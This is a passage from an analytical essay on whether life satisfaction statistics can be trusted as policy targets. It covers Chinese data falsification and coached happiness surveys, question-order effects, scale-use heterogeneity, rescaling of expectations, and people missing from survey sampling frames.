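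The same month, Auditor General Hou Kai presented the annual audit of government finances, which the research firm Trivium China summarises in *Cooking the books* (2026). Twenty-one provinces and municipalities had inflated their 2025 revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan, using circular payments like Nanning's. Seventeen counties had exaggerated the expected income of projects worth 12.2 billion yuan to borrow for them. Six per cent of the indebted local investment companies that the auditors checked had got off an official list of debtors without really clearing their debts, in some cases by deleting records. The audit also found that dozens of counties had diverted nearly 28 billion yuan of farming funds, partly to repay debts, according to Caixin's *China Audit Reveals Billions of Rural Funds Diverted for Local Debt* (2026).

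Punishment has clearly not ended the practice. Nanning's scheme inflated revenue for 2024, the year of the amendments, so it is weak evidence of whether they work. The 60 billion yuan is better evidence because it comes from the first full year after them. It is only about 0.3 per cent of the 21.7 trillion yuan national budget of 2023, but auditors probably did not check everywhere. It is harder to judge whether falsification has become rarer. Christopher Beddor, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, told Lim that Chinese data had improved over 15 years, though unevenly. Trivium China finds the same methods on a broadly similar scale in each recent audit.

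Trivium China blames incentives that have not changed. Revenue growth still counts in officials' evaluations, and counties and townships often have to meet revenue targets before they receive subsidies. An official who honestly reports a missed target may therefore lose both a promotion and the money to pay for local services. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) notes that the property slump has made the targets harder to reach by reducing income from land.

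Punishment also tends to come late. Liaoning's admission came more than two years after the last false figures, and Xiong observes that such confessions typically follow a leader's fall in a corruption case. A leader who expects to have moved on by then, or who has good political protection, has little to fear. Lower growth targets have probably reduced the temptation to falsify GDP more than threats have, but that is a guess. Nian (2023) notes in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* that there is relatively little causal evidence on what reduces manipulation.

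### From GDP to household surveys

Provincial figures for household consumption add up to almost exactly China's national total, but those for investment do not. The consumption figures come largely from household surveys, as life satisfaction data do. Officials may find surveys harder to falsify than their own records, or they may not have tried, since they won promotion for growth and investment, not for consumption. The second explanation deserves some weight, because officials in Jiangsu province did coach residents when a survey mattered to them.

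Life satisfaction scores have no equivalent of the VAT check, because no local government loses money when its residents report an 8. That would change if the central government gave more help to unhappy places, since a district that inflated its score would then receive less. Chinese provinces already face this trade-off, because reporting higher output can mean sending more tax to the centre. Xiong's model of it is

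local revenue = t × true GDP − c × reported GDP

where t is the share of output that the province collects in tax and c is the share it must pass on. If c is 10 per cent, overstating GDP by 5 per cent costs the province 0.5 per cent of its GDP. This discourages exaggeration, but the leader who gains the promotion is not the one who bears most of the cost.

False reporting can severely harm residents. Xiong's most extreme example is the famine of 1959 to 1961, when regional leaders overstated grain harvests to show support for Mao Zedong's plans. As a result, the state may have taken too much grain from the countryside. It provided no famine relief for the first two years and continued to export grain. Xiong does not expect a repeat, because the central government now has many other sources of information about the economy. It would have fewer ways to discover that many people in a district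 with a high life satisfaction score needed help.

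## Coached answers and survey design that favours the government

Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that nobody can trust a national happiness index once a government makes raising it a policy goal, even if the index was accurate before. They expect governments to manipulate the survey and citizens to misstate their happiness to help or hurt the government. Their examples of past manipulation come from economic statistics, such as unemployment figures that leave out the long-term unemployed. In a more direct example, local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu told residents what to say, a method Frey and Gallus do not discuss.

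### The Jiangsu surveys

At the end of 2008, pollsters working for Jiangsu province telephoned samples of residents in its cities and counties to ask about their living standards and happiness. The surveys were meant to show which places had become a "well-off society", a Communist Party goal. According to China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results*, they were a major initiative of Li Yuanchao, a former party secretary of the province. Li had since become head of the party department that handles senior appointments, which probably gave local leaders another reason to care about the results.

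In a post that China Digital Times republished in translation, the blogger Guo Yukuan retells a Nanjing Morning News report about Shiqiao, a town in Nanjing. Villagers there received a booklet of model answers to 16 questions. It told them to rate their happiness "between 90 and 100" on a scale from 0 to 100, and to give their family's 2008 income as "more than 8,000 yuan". Village officials promised 2,000 yuan, a quarter of that sum, to anyone who received a call and gave the booklet's answers.

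On the day of the survey, many home telephones in Shiqiao were out of service. Residents who went to complain found more than 100 others with the same problem. Most were reportedly poor or had argued with village officials. Service returned that afternoon, just after the survey ended. The timing is suspicious, though it does not prove that officials cut the lines. If they did, they were keeping unhappy people out of the sample as well as coaching the rest.

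In the city of Qidong, 94.8 per cent of respondents expressed "complete happiness". According to *Peasants bribed to be 'happy'*, an opinion column in Shanghai Daily, the party secretary boasted to China National Radio that this was the highest figure in the province. Villagers told the broadcaster that they had to claim an income of 8,500 yuan per person, although they earned far less.

An answer sheet from Gaochun, a county near Nanjing, shows how detailed the coaching could be. Residents were to say that the county was well-off and that their lives had improved since 2007. On housing, roads, safety and air quality, they could choose between "satisfied" and "pretty satisfied". They could say whether or not they owned a computer, and were to give their true age, address, occupation and education. Whether or not this was intended, the varied answers and true background details would have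 made coached interviews harder to recognise. A single blogger's account, also translated by China Digital Times, describes a county that closed its schools on the day of the survey so that pupils could get to the telephone before their parents and give the prepared answers.

Nobody knows how much the coaching raised the scores, because there are no uncoached results from the same places to compare them with. Coaching could have had a large effect even if few residents complied. Suppose honest answers would have averaged 70 out of 100, and one resident in five followed the booklet and said 95. The average would rise by 5 points, equivalent to half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. That is more than ten times the estimated direct effect of moving 5% of adults from unemployment into work.

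Random sampling made the coaching hard to hide. Officials could not know whom the pollsters would call, so they had to instruct whole villages, and some villagers talked to journalists. Asking factual questions did not prevent coaching, since officials also supplied answers about income, but an investigator could have checked those answers against wages and harvests.

### Later cases in China

ChinaFile reports that Chinese state and party bodies have run thousands of opinion polls, on subjects from hospital services to food safety. Some cover whether local officials follow the law. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes a strategy in which higher authorities collect raw data themselves because local officials distort what they pass up. Polls suit this strategy, but by coaching respondents, local officials can distort the raw data as well.

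*花式“讨好评”，难获“真满意”* (2023), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes several more recent attempts. A resident of a city in central China received text messages asking people to speak up for their home town if a pollster rang. The messages said that the answer "very satisfied" would encourage the sender to keep up the good work. In a village in the Dabie Mountains, a reporter found a sheet with 11 questions and their answers, and one villager asked what was left for the respondent to say.

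Another local government's police and justice authorities circulated a notice telling people to avoid lukewarm phrases such as "not bad" and "average". Anyone who answered "satisfied" and "safe" could collect 100 to 300 yuan by providing a recording of the call. Survey answers are normally confidential, but a recording would let officials check whether respondents had given the answers they were paid for. The party disciplined six local officials over the survey.

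Coaching of this kind is illegal. *基本公共服务满意度调查制度* (国家统计局, 2025), the Chinese statistics bureau's rules for a 2026 survey of satisfaction with public services, reprints the law that forbids officials to tell respondents to give false data, or even to hint at it. A text message that only mentions how encouraging "very satisfied" would be is a borderline case under that ban.

These later surveys asked about public services and safety, and only the Jiangsu surveys asked about happiness. Coaching would work equally well for a life satisfaction question. The cases do not show how common coaching is, because they came to light through complaints and journalists, and there is no count of the surveys that officials left alone.

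### Choices that nobody has to lie about

A national government that controls its statistical office has less conspicuous options, which Frey and Gallus list in the order they would arise in a survey. The government can try to influence the news before the interviews begin, and it can choose the order of the questions and which groups to leave out. When people do not respond, it can keep contacting those likely to be happy and give up on those in areas of high unemployment. It can then discard very low answers as insincere. If the result is still disappointing, it can promote a different index, such as one based on how much of the day people spend in a bad mood.

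Invented figures show how much two of these choices could raise the mean. Suppose 80 per cent of a sample are contented people who average 7.5, and 20 per cent are struggling people who average 5.5. The true mean is 7.1, and the survey produces that figure if half of each group responds. If interviewers then call back only the contented group and raise its response rate to 70 per cent, the mean becomes 7.2. Alternatively, suppose 1 per cent of respondents answer 0 or 1, in equal numbers. Deleting them as outliers raises the mean from 7.1 to about 7.17. In both cases, every answer counted is genuine, and a statistician could defend the decision in a technical appendix.

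The British government made similar choices in the 1980s, when it changed how it counted unemployment after the figure had become politically important (Frey and Stutzer, 2011, *The use of happiness research for public policy*). The headline figure came to depend on how many people claimed benefits, so stricter benefit rules also reduced measured unemployment. A critic noted that all but one of the changes had lowered the figure. Each change might have had a good reason, but honest technical revisions should not nearly all favour the government.

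### The effect of question order

In an experiment from 6 January to 5 April 2009, Gallup put political questions to a random half of the respondents in its American poll immediately before asking them to rate their lives on the ladder question. The other half got no political questions. The first group rated their lives about 0.6 points lower.

Unemployed Americans rated their lives about 0.8 points lower than comparable people in full-time work, so three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much as the political questions did. About 16 questions later, people who had answered the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living.

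Changes in the political questions hid the effect of the financial crisis on the published average. With a correction for question order, the average fell from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. Without the correction, it was higher at the end of that period than at the start. A government with a target based on the uncorrected figure would have appeared to improve people's lives during a deep recession, without anyone intending to mislead.

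Gallup found a fairly simple remedy. On 6 April 2009 it began following the political questions with one about whether respondents were satisfied with their personal lives, to turn their thoughts back to themselves. The gap between the two halves of the sample shrank to less than 0.1 points. It vanished in August, when Gallup also stopped asking whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country.

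Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the last question lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of the country's direction. Asking such a question early in the survey would therefore lower the score much more under an unpopular government than under a popular one. If the unpopular government removed the question, the score would rise and the survey would arguably be better.

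Other changes can improve a survey and also make the government look better. In an experiment with university students, *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* compared a survey that went straight to overall life satisfaction with one that first asked about particular areas of life. The additional questions raised average life satisfaction and made the answers less scattered and, by the researchers' tests, more reliable and valid. A statistical office could adopt this order for good scientific reasons and report a higher score as a result. The new figure would be misleading if it were compared with the old one as if the survey had not changed. Gallup could measure the effect of its questions only because it had given each version to a random half of the same sample.

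Frey and Gallus think subjective answers are easier to manipulate than most of the data behind GDP, because they can't be checked against anything observable. The American evidence supports them on questionnaire design, since changing a few words can affect the results more than a recession does. They also conclude that the index becomes untrustworthy as soon as it is a policy goal, but this is true only if the government can act on its incentive to manipulate it. A statistical office that publishes its questionnaire and refuses to take instructions from ministers would block most of the methods they list, though it would not stop a local official from handing out answer sheets.

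### Whether respondents answer strategically

Frey and Gallus also expect respondents to misreport their happiness without being prompted. A left-wing person under a right-wing government might report being less happy than they are to show disapproval, and a right-wing person might report being happier. Misreporting has no downside for the respondent except perhaps a bad conscience, which Frey and Gallus doubt would trouble many people. They do not predict whether the average would rise or fall, because that depends on the size of each group and how much its members exaggerate.

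Even if government supporters and opponents largely cancelled each other out, the remaining error could mislead anyone tracking small changes. Suppose 45 per cent of people support the government and add half a point to their answers, while 35 per cent oppose it and subtract half a point. The average is then 0.05 points too high, and if the two shares swap, it becomes 0.05 points too low. This swing of 0.1 points is larger than the corrected fall in Gallup's average between 2008 and the end of 2010, and it would come entirely from a change in the government's popularity.

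People have little self-interested reason to misreport their happiness in a national survey. In a sample of 1,000, someone who says 3 instead of 7 lowers the average by 0.004 points, which will not change any policy. People might still misreport to express an opinion, just as they vote in elections they cannot expect to decide. The incentive is stronger when the answers affect respondents more directly. Frey and Stutzer suggest that if regions with low happiness received more public money, residents could attract funding by under-reporting their happiness. They also consider courts that award accident victims more compensation if they are slow to adapt to an injury, which would give victims a strong personal reason to claim they had not adapted.

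Direct evidence of such behaviour is very thin, and O'Connor knew of none in 2022. The American finding about people who disapproved of the country's direction seems to fit Frey and Gallus's prediction, but thinking about a disappointing government may simply have put those people in a worse mood. A good test would be to tell a random half of respondents that their town's funding depended on its average life satisfaction, then compare their answers with everyone else's. Student satisfaction surveys that feed into university rankings might offer a real-world version of this test, since students benefit if employers think highly of their university.

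The closest experiments concern trust in China's government. In one, Lei and Lu (2017) told some participants that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey and gave the others a standard interview, according to a summary quoted in Hickel's *Support for government in China*. Those told of the sponsorship were not significantly more likely to refuse to answer, and did not report more trust in the political system. This counts against the idea that respondents adjust their answers to suit the sponsor, though less so if participants given the standard interview already assumed that the authorities would see their answers. The experiment also concerns fear of the authorities, whereas Frey and Gallus are mainly concerned with people who want to reward or punish a government.

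Other researchers have used list experiments, which let people reveal an opinion without stating it. Everyone sees a list of statements and says only how many they agree with. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement. If their average count is 2.65 and the other half's is 2.0, about 65 per cent agree with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government when asked directly. In the more recent list experiments that Hickel collects, estimated trust in or support for national leaders and institutions was between 62 and 77 per cent.

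The difference may overstate how much people conceal, because the studies used different questions and samples. A list experiment within the 2013 World Values Survey found trust only 4 percentage points lower than direct questions did. List experiments are also harder to answer, and the resulting mistakes may distort the results more than the dishonesty the method is meant to remove. Hickel uses these objections, along with tests of unconscious attitudes that gave results similar to direct questions, to argue that Chinese people mostly answer honestly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* takes the opposite view. According to a summary from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, its authors want scholars to stop using direct questions to measure public opinion in repressive countries.

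In the list experiment, support for President Xi Jinping was about 20 percentage points higher among the Han majority than among ethnic minorities, whereas direct questions had shown higher support among minorities. If the same thing happened with life satisfaction, the group with the most to fear could appear to be the most content, even if most people in the country answered honestly. A government that used the scores to decide where help was needed would then send it to the wrong people.

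## How people use the scale and how their reference points move

Two people who answer honestly, without coaching, can mean different things by a 7. The number depends both on how well they feel their lives are going and on how they use the scale. A simple model treats the relationship as a straight line:

report = shifter + stretcher × wellbeing

The shifter raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. The stretcher sets how far apart their answers are compared with the average respondent's. If it is above 1, their answers spread over more of the scale, and if it is below 1, they are closer together. Wellbeing here means the number the average respondent would give in the same state.

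Suppose Ana has a wellbeing of 6, a shifter of −2 and a stretcher of 1.5, while Ben has a wellbeing of 8, a shifter of 1 and a stretcher of 0.75. Both report 7. If a policy then raises each person's wellbeing by one point, Ana's report rises by 1.5 and Ben's by 0.75. A mayor whose bonus depends on the average report would therefore gain more by helping people with large stretchers, even if others would benefit just as much.

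### Calibration questions

Researchers cannot estimate a person's shifter or stretcher from a life satisfaction answer alone. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) estimate both with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. In one set, respondents see three shaded circles and rate how dark each one is from 0 to 100.

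The researchers then compare each respondent's ratings with the average ratings. If three circles get average ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and one respondent rates them 45, 55 and 65, that person's ratings follow the line 30 + 0.5 × average rating, where 30 is the shifter and 0.5 is the stretcher. In practice the researchers measure the shifter near 60, the point around which people's answers tend to pivot. At an average rating of 60, this respondent's line also gives 60, so the shifter measured there is zero.

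The survey had 18 calibration questions, nine about pictures and nine about vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations, such as having a poor memory. Respondents also rated 33 aspects of their own lives on the same 0-to-100 scale. They were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 5,970 who completed the survey in 2022, the main analysis included 3,358 who passed quality checks.

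Respondents used the scale very differently. The shifter, which captures how high or low a person's answers tend to sit on the scale, had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The stretcher, which captures how widely a person spreads their answers, lay between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95 per cent of respondents. Roughly three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one topic to another. Age, income, education and other characteristics explained only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent in stretchers. Most of the differences were therefore between people within the same group, and these largely cancel out in an average. Adjusting for scale use raised mean life satisfaction only from 65.9 to 66.9.

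As a check, respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. Before adjustment, people who differed by one standard deviation in actual height differed by an average of 0.49 standard deviations in rated height. Adjustment raised this figure to 0.85, and raised the equivalent figure for weight from 0.40 to 0.91. The adjustment also removes random error, which probably explains part of the improvement.

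### Which comparisons change

The adjustment matters more for some wellbeing questions than for others. The table gives the estimated difference associated with each characteristic, in points on the 0-to-100 scale, after allowing for the other characteristics.

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, unadjusted | Life satisfaction, adjusted | Freedom from anxiety, unadjusted | Freedom from anxiety, adjusted |
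|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Each step up in religious attendance | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |

Adjusting for differences in how people use the scale halves the apparent link between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety, but has little effect on most of the life satisfaction results. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to where the answers fall on the scale. Different groups use the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for freedom from anxiety.

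The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) presents two very favourable public evaluations of the paper. Caspar Kaiser, a wellbeing researcher at Warwick Business School, thinks the paper's most important result is the small changes for life satisfaction, which would be good news for the field if they hold up. But Kaiser wants the method tested in other countries and in traditional household surveys, and compared with the existing statistical method for correcting scale use.

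Kaiser also wants a version for surveys that follow the same people over time. Researchers often compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the effect of a constant shifter but not that of a changing shifter or of the stretcher. When 2,472 respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, only 55 per cent of the variation in shifters had persisted, compared with 89 per cent for stretchers.

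The other evaluator, Alberto Prati, worries about cost. Large surveys have little room for extra questions, and it is unclear how well the correction works with only two or three. Prati suspects that cost is one reason survey organisations have not widely adopted vignettes in the 20 years since researchers proposed them for this purpose.

### Could unequal steps reverse a ranking?

Putting everyone's answers on a common scale does not make its steps equal. Moving from 2 to 3 could be a larger or smaller improvement than moving from 7 to 8. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this undermines almost every comparison of average happiness. Stretching some steps and shrinking others can reverse such a comparison while keeping the answers in the same order.

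Suppose everyone in Evenham answers 6, while in Splitford half the residents answer 2 and half answer 8. Evenham has the higher mean answer, 6 against 5. But if the steps from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 each represent more than twice as much wellbeing as each step between 2 and 6, Splitford has the higher mean wellbeing.

Whether this matters depends on how unequal the steps really are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure the inequality as

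C = √(variance of the step sizes ÷ largest possible variance)

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step accounts for the whole scale. A value just above 0.09 is enough to put Splitford ahead.

They estimated C in four ways with a sample of 1,268 British adults. They told a random half to treat the steps as equal, then compared the two halves' answers. They compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, and did the same for weight. Finally, they asked people to show with sliders how they had spaced the numbers. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, so people's use of the scale is close to linear, but not close enough to make Evenham's lead safe.

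The methods gave conflicting results on which steps are wider. The experiment with instructions suggested slightly wider steps at the bottom of the life satisfaction scale, which would increase Evenham's lead. The height ratings suggested wider steps near the top, which would reduce it. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) argue that long interviews also count against the usual assumptions that people use the scale linearly and in the same way as one another.

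Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 1,610 regressions from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals to see how many results could reverse if the answers were spaced differently. About 20 per cent could change direction under some spacing with a C below 0.15. If only the order of the answers counts, the share rises to about 60 per cent. Both figures assume the least favourable spacing for each result, which may not be the one that respondents use. Results with strong statistical support were much less vulnerable, and about 94 per cent of those originally significant at the 0.1 per cent level stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under any spacing.

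Respacing the scale can't reverse some comparisons. If a policy moves some people from 2 to 7 and leaves everyone else where they were, the mean rises however large each step is. Bond and Lang object even to these comparisons because people who give the same answer can differ in how they feel. A policy could move a few people up a number while making many others slightly worse off without changing their answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested for this by asking people to place themselves more precisely within the number they had chosen. They found little systematic variation in these positions by income, unemployment or other characteristics.

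Other researchers have proposed different replies. One is to compare medians, which avoids the problem of unequal steps because stretching the scale does not change who is in the middle. Another is to use response times to learn something about differences among people who all say 7, since people tend to answer faster when they are far from the border between two numbers.

The size of an effect is harder to defend than its direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income can vary by a factor of ten if the steps between points on the scale are even mildly unequal. A treasury may therefore know that a job scheme and a cash benefit both raise life satisfaction, but not which does so for less money.

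### A campaign that changes only the answers

Suppose a government campaign encourages people to rate things more positively. It raises everyone's shifter by 0.3 on a 0-to-10 scale but improves nobody's life. Mean reported life satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.3.

General calibration questions can show whether the campaign changed how people use the scale, if the statistical office asks them both before and after it. If the average rating of the same circle rises from 5.5 to 5.8, the office can subtract 0.3 from the new life satisfaction score. Asking the questions only afterwards would not reveal a shift that everyone shares, because Benjamin and colleagues set the average shifter in the population to zero in each survey.

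A few questions can be enough to detect the shift. With as much variation as they found, asking two calibration questions of 1,000 people before the campaign and another 1,000 afterwards would measure the change in the average shifter with a standard error of about 0.07 points, which is precise enough to detect a change of 0.3. Prati's concern about short sets of questions applies more to estimating stretchers.

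The method fails if the campaign changes only how people answer the life satisfaction question. Posters might say that anyone with a home and a loving family should count their life as at least an 8. Residents would raise their life satisfaction answers but rate the circles as before, so the office would subtract nothing. Officials who coach residents would cause the same problem, since they would have no reason to mention circles.

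Vignettes about life satisfaction might catch this narrower shift. Respondents would rate an imaginary person's life once before the campaign and once after it, and their ratings should rise if they now apply a more generous standard. But a vignette cannot describe a whole life, so respondents may fill in the gaps from their own, and they may not apply the posters' advice to a stranger. According to Kaiser's evaluation, different people are more likely to perceive a circle in the same way than a wellbeing vignette, but they are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own lives when they rate the vignette. It is unclear whether any single question can avoid this trade-off.

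Randomised trials have the same weakness. Random assignment ensures that people in a therapy programme and people on its waiting list use the scale similarly at the start. But if the therapy teaches people to judge their lives less harshly, the two groups may use the scale differently by the end.

### Adaptation and rescaling

People's standards also change without a campaign. Suppose new jobs and a new hospital raise a town's average score from 6 to 7. Five years later the average is back at 6, although the jobs and the hospital are still there.

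When a gain in reported wellbeing fades, people may have adapted, so that the feeling itself has faded, or they may have rescaled, which means they now use the scale differently. Mark Fabian calls this second shift scale norming. The score is accurate if people have adapted, because the benefit was temporary, but if they have rescaled, it no longer reflects a benefit that has lasted.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference with two equations:

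adaptation: report = f(feeling(circumstances, expectations))

rescaling: report = f(feeling(circumstances), expectations)

Higher expectations can make people less satisfied with the same circumstances, which is adaptation, or lead them to report a lower score for the same level of satisfaction, which is rescaling. Either can produce the same series of scores, and both may happen at once.

Rescaling is plausible because the ends of the scale have no fixed meaning. On the ladder question, 10 stands for the best possible life, and people's idea of that life improves as living standards rise. If the distance between the worst and best possible lives grows by a tenth while the worst stays the same, people who once rated a feeling 8 would now rate it 7.3. If both ends instead move up by two points, they would rate it 6.

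### Using people's memories

Prati and Senik try to correct for rescaling by asking people how satisfied they were in the past. Someone might have answered 7 last year, answer 7 again today, but now rate last year as a 6. Both of today's answers use today's scale, so the comparison between them suggests an improvement of one point that the annual scores miss. If the scale has shifted without stretching, the calculation is

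change in satisfaction = today's answer − last year's satisfaction as remembered today

They applied this approach to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, and the corrected index rose substantially. How closely it followed GDP per person depended on whether they assumed that the scale had shifted or stretched. On this reading, Americans' lives improved even though Easterlin found flat happiness scores.

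Rescaling can also hide harm. Average life satisfaction in many countries barely changed in 2020, when more than half the world's population was under lockdown. Ukrainians reported about the same average in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. In both cases the corrected index fell, and Prati and Senik attribute the difference to people lowering their idea of what a good life could be. A Ukrainian government that aimed to keep average life satisfaction at its 2018 level would have roughly met that target in 2023, despite the war.

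This approach depends heavily on how well people remember their feelings. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik compared how satisfied with life more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany had said they were with how satisfied they later remembered being. On average, people understated how happy they had been. Happy people remembered more improvement than their earlier answers implied, and unhappy people remembered more decline. Prati and Senik interpreted these gaps as memory errors, whereas the 2026 paper interprets the same kind of gap mainly as rescaling.

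The 2026 paper allows for memory errors but assumes their average size is constant. That assumption is doubtful if the errors depend on present mood. Ukrainians who were miserable in 2023 might have remembered 2018 as better than it felt at the time, and the corrected index would then exaggerate the fall.

Two of the paper's other findings support the idea that people rescale, though not conclusively. Most respondents said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed somewhat. Life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in the corrected index as in ordinary life satisfaction. But if people infer their past satisfaction from what was happening in their lives, events would explain more of the index even without rescaling.

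Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, so that forgetting could not easily account for the results, and still found evidence of scale norming. Kaiser had earlier tested whether a person's answers are comparable over time, using a simpler question about whether people felt more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year before. People did not have to remember a number, but their answers cannot show how much their use of the scale has changed. In British data, allowing for changes in scale use did not significantly strengthen the link between income and satisfaction relative to other factors.

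The size of the correction matters a great deal when governments or charities compare programmes. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* describes a hypothetical programme that raises the average answer from 5 to 5.5. If participants later say that their original 5 was really a 3, the estimated gain is 2.5 points instead of 0.5. That estimate assumes the whole two-point gap comes from rescaling, and if the gap is entirely a memory error, the gain is still 0.5.

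### Does lowering expectations make people better off?

A government could try to raise life satisfaction by lowering what people expect. It might censor news about richer countries, or teach pupils to be content with little. Suppose the average answer rises from 6 to 7 while incomes, health and everything else stay the same. Whether people are better off depends on what has happened to their feelings and on what wellbeing is.

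If people have only changed how they use the scale, they feel the same as before despite reporting a higher score. But in Easterlin's theory, satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to, so people who lower their aspirations really do become more satisfied.

Asking people to rate the previous year would not show whether they feel better now or have only rescaled their answers. If they have only rescaled, they should now give last year a 7 as well, since it felt the same as this year. But Easterlin argued that people asked about the past recall their circumstances, not their feelings, and judge those circumstances by their present aspirations. If so, people who felt worse last year would also give it a 7.

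Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of feelings, so on their view, if people do feel better, they are better off for as long as the feeling lasts. A hedonist could still object to the policy if contented citizens stopped demanding reforms that would have made them happier in the long run.

Standard welfare economics instead judges wellbeing by people's informed preferences, as do Benjamin and colleagues. Residents who are content only because the government has hidden how people live elsewhere might want something different if they knew. By this standard, censorship has not made them better off just by making them satisfied.

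People who know all the relevant facts may still be glad to have lowered their expectations. Someone may be happier after they stop comparing their house with a rich neighbour's, and a person with a permanent disability may give up an old ambition and find others that matter as much. It would be odd to insist that these people are no better off just because their circumstances have not improved, and a government that overruled their judgement could be accused of paternalism.

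Cases are harder when people's preferences themselves have changed. Someone who grew up being told to want little may, even with full information, choose a life that others would consider deprived. Defenders of life satisfaction as a goal can say that the person's own verdict should count, however they came to it. Critics reply that this allows a government to satisfy people by first restricting what they want. Under a life satisfaction target, the government gets the same credit for restricting people's wants, which may well be cheaper, as for improving their lives.

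## Averages, sampling frames and the people they hide

A national average can rise because unhappy people drop out of it, even if everyone who remains answers honestly and uses the scale as before. People can be left out at almost every stage between the population and the published figure, usually unintentionally.

| Stage | What the survey office does | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Lists the homes or telephone numbers it can draw from | Prisoners, care-home residents, soldiers in barracks, homeless people, people without telephones |
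| Sample | Picks some of them at random | Small groups with too few respondents to report on |
| Response | Tries to interview the people it picked | People who refuse, are never at home, speak another language or are too ill |
| Weighting | Gives extra weight to answers from under-represented groups | Members of those groups who differ from the ones who answered |
| Mean | Adds up the weighted answers and divides | Nobody, but a few very low scores barely affect the result |

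### Who is outside the frame

Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* lists three groups that household surveys in developing countries omit by design: homeless people, people in institutions, and nomads and other mobile populations. In practice, the surveys also under-represent slum residents, people in fragile households and people in dangerous areas. Carr-Hill estimates that the sampling frames miss 250 million people worldwide, and these groups include many of the very poorest.

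The estimate is rough. Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* puts the figure at 300 to 350 million. According to ODI, a British development think tank, the estimates in the first paper leave out homeless people, so the true number could be higher. Thomson-Browne's *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of gridded population sampling* (2020) argues that surveys are probably missing a growing number of vulnerable people, because survey methods in poorer countries have changed little in forty years while populations have changed a great deal.

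Rich countries fail to count some people too. *Finding and Counting Difficult to Reach Population Groups in the UK* (Carr-Hill, 2018) mentions refugees and irregular migrants who are reluctant to be interviewed, and residents of tower blocks where the lifts often break down.

The Gallup World Poll supplies the scores for the annual World Happiness Report. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) describes the poll as representing more than 98 per cent of the world's adults, but that figure seems to include all adults in the countries covered, even those an interviewer could not reach. The sampling frame leaves out soldiers and people in institutions. Where Gallup interviews face to face, a household must have its own cooking facilities, and interviewers skip rooming houses, dormitories and barracks, so a migrant worker who sleeps in a company dormitory and eats in its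 canteen has no chance of selection.

Gallup also leaves out places that are unsafe for interviewers or that they can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. In India in 2023, it excluded the north-eastern states, Jammu and Kashmir, and remote islands, which together have less than 10 per cent of the population. In Saudi Arabia it interviewed people by telephone in Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu, so a worker who spoke only Bengali could not take part. Where interviews are face to face, interviewers replace households that refuse, so Gallup can reach its usual 1,000 interviews however many people refuse.

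Leaving out a small group has a limited effect on a national mean. If 2 per cent of adults are outside the sampling frame and score two points lower on average than everyone else, the published mean is 0.04 points too high. That error is still nearly twice the estimated direct gain from moving 5 per cent of adults from unemployment into work.

### Falling response in Britain

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) takes its main wellbeing figures from the Annual Population Survey, which combines part of the Labour Force Survey with extra local interviews. According to ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025), the survey does not cover care homes or other communal establishments.

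The survey also gets no wellbeing answers from many people in the homes it covers. One member of a household can answer questions about another's job but not about their life satisfaction, so only about 90,000 of the 145,000 respondents give valid wellbeing answers. Someone too ill to talk to an interviewer may therefore appear in the employment figures but not in the wellbeing average. In the Labour Force Survey for January to March 2026, ONS relied on someone else's answers for 43 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 37 per cent of all adults.

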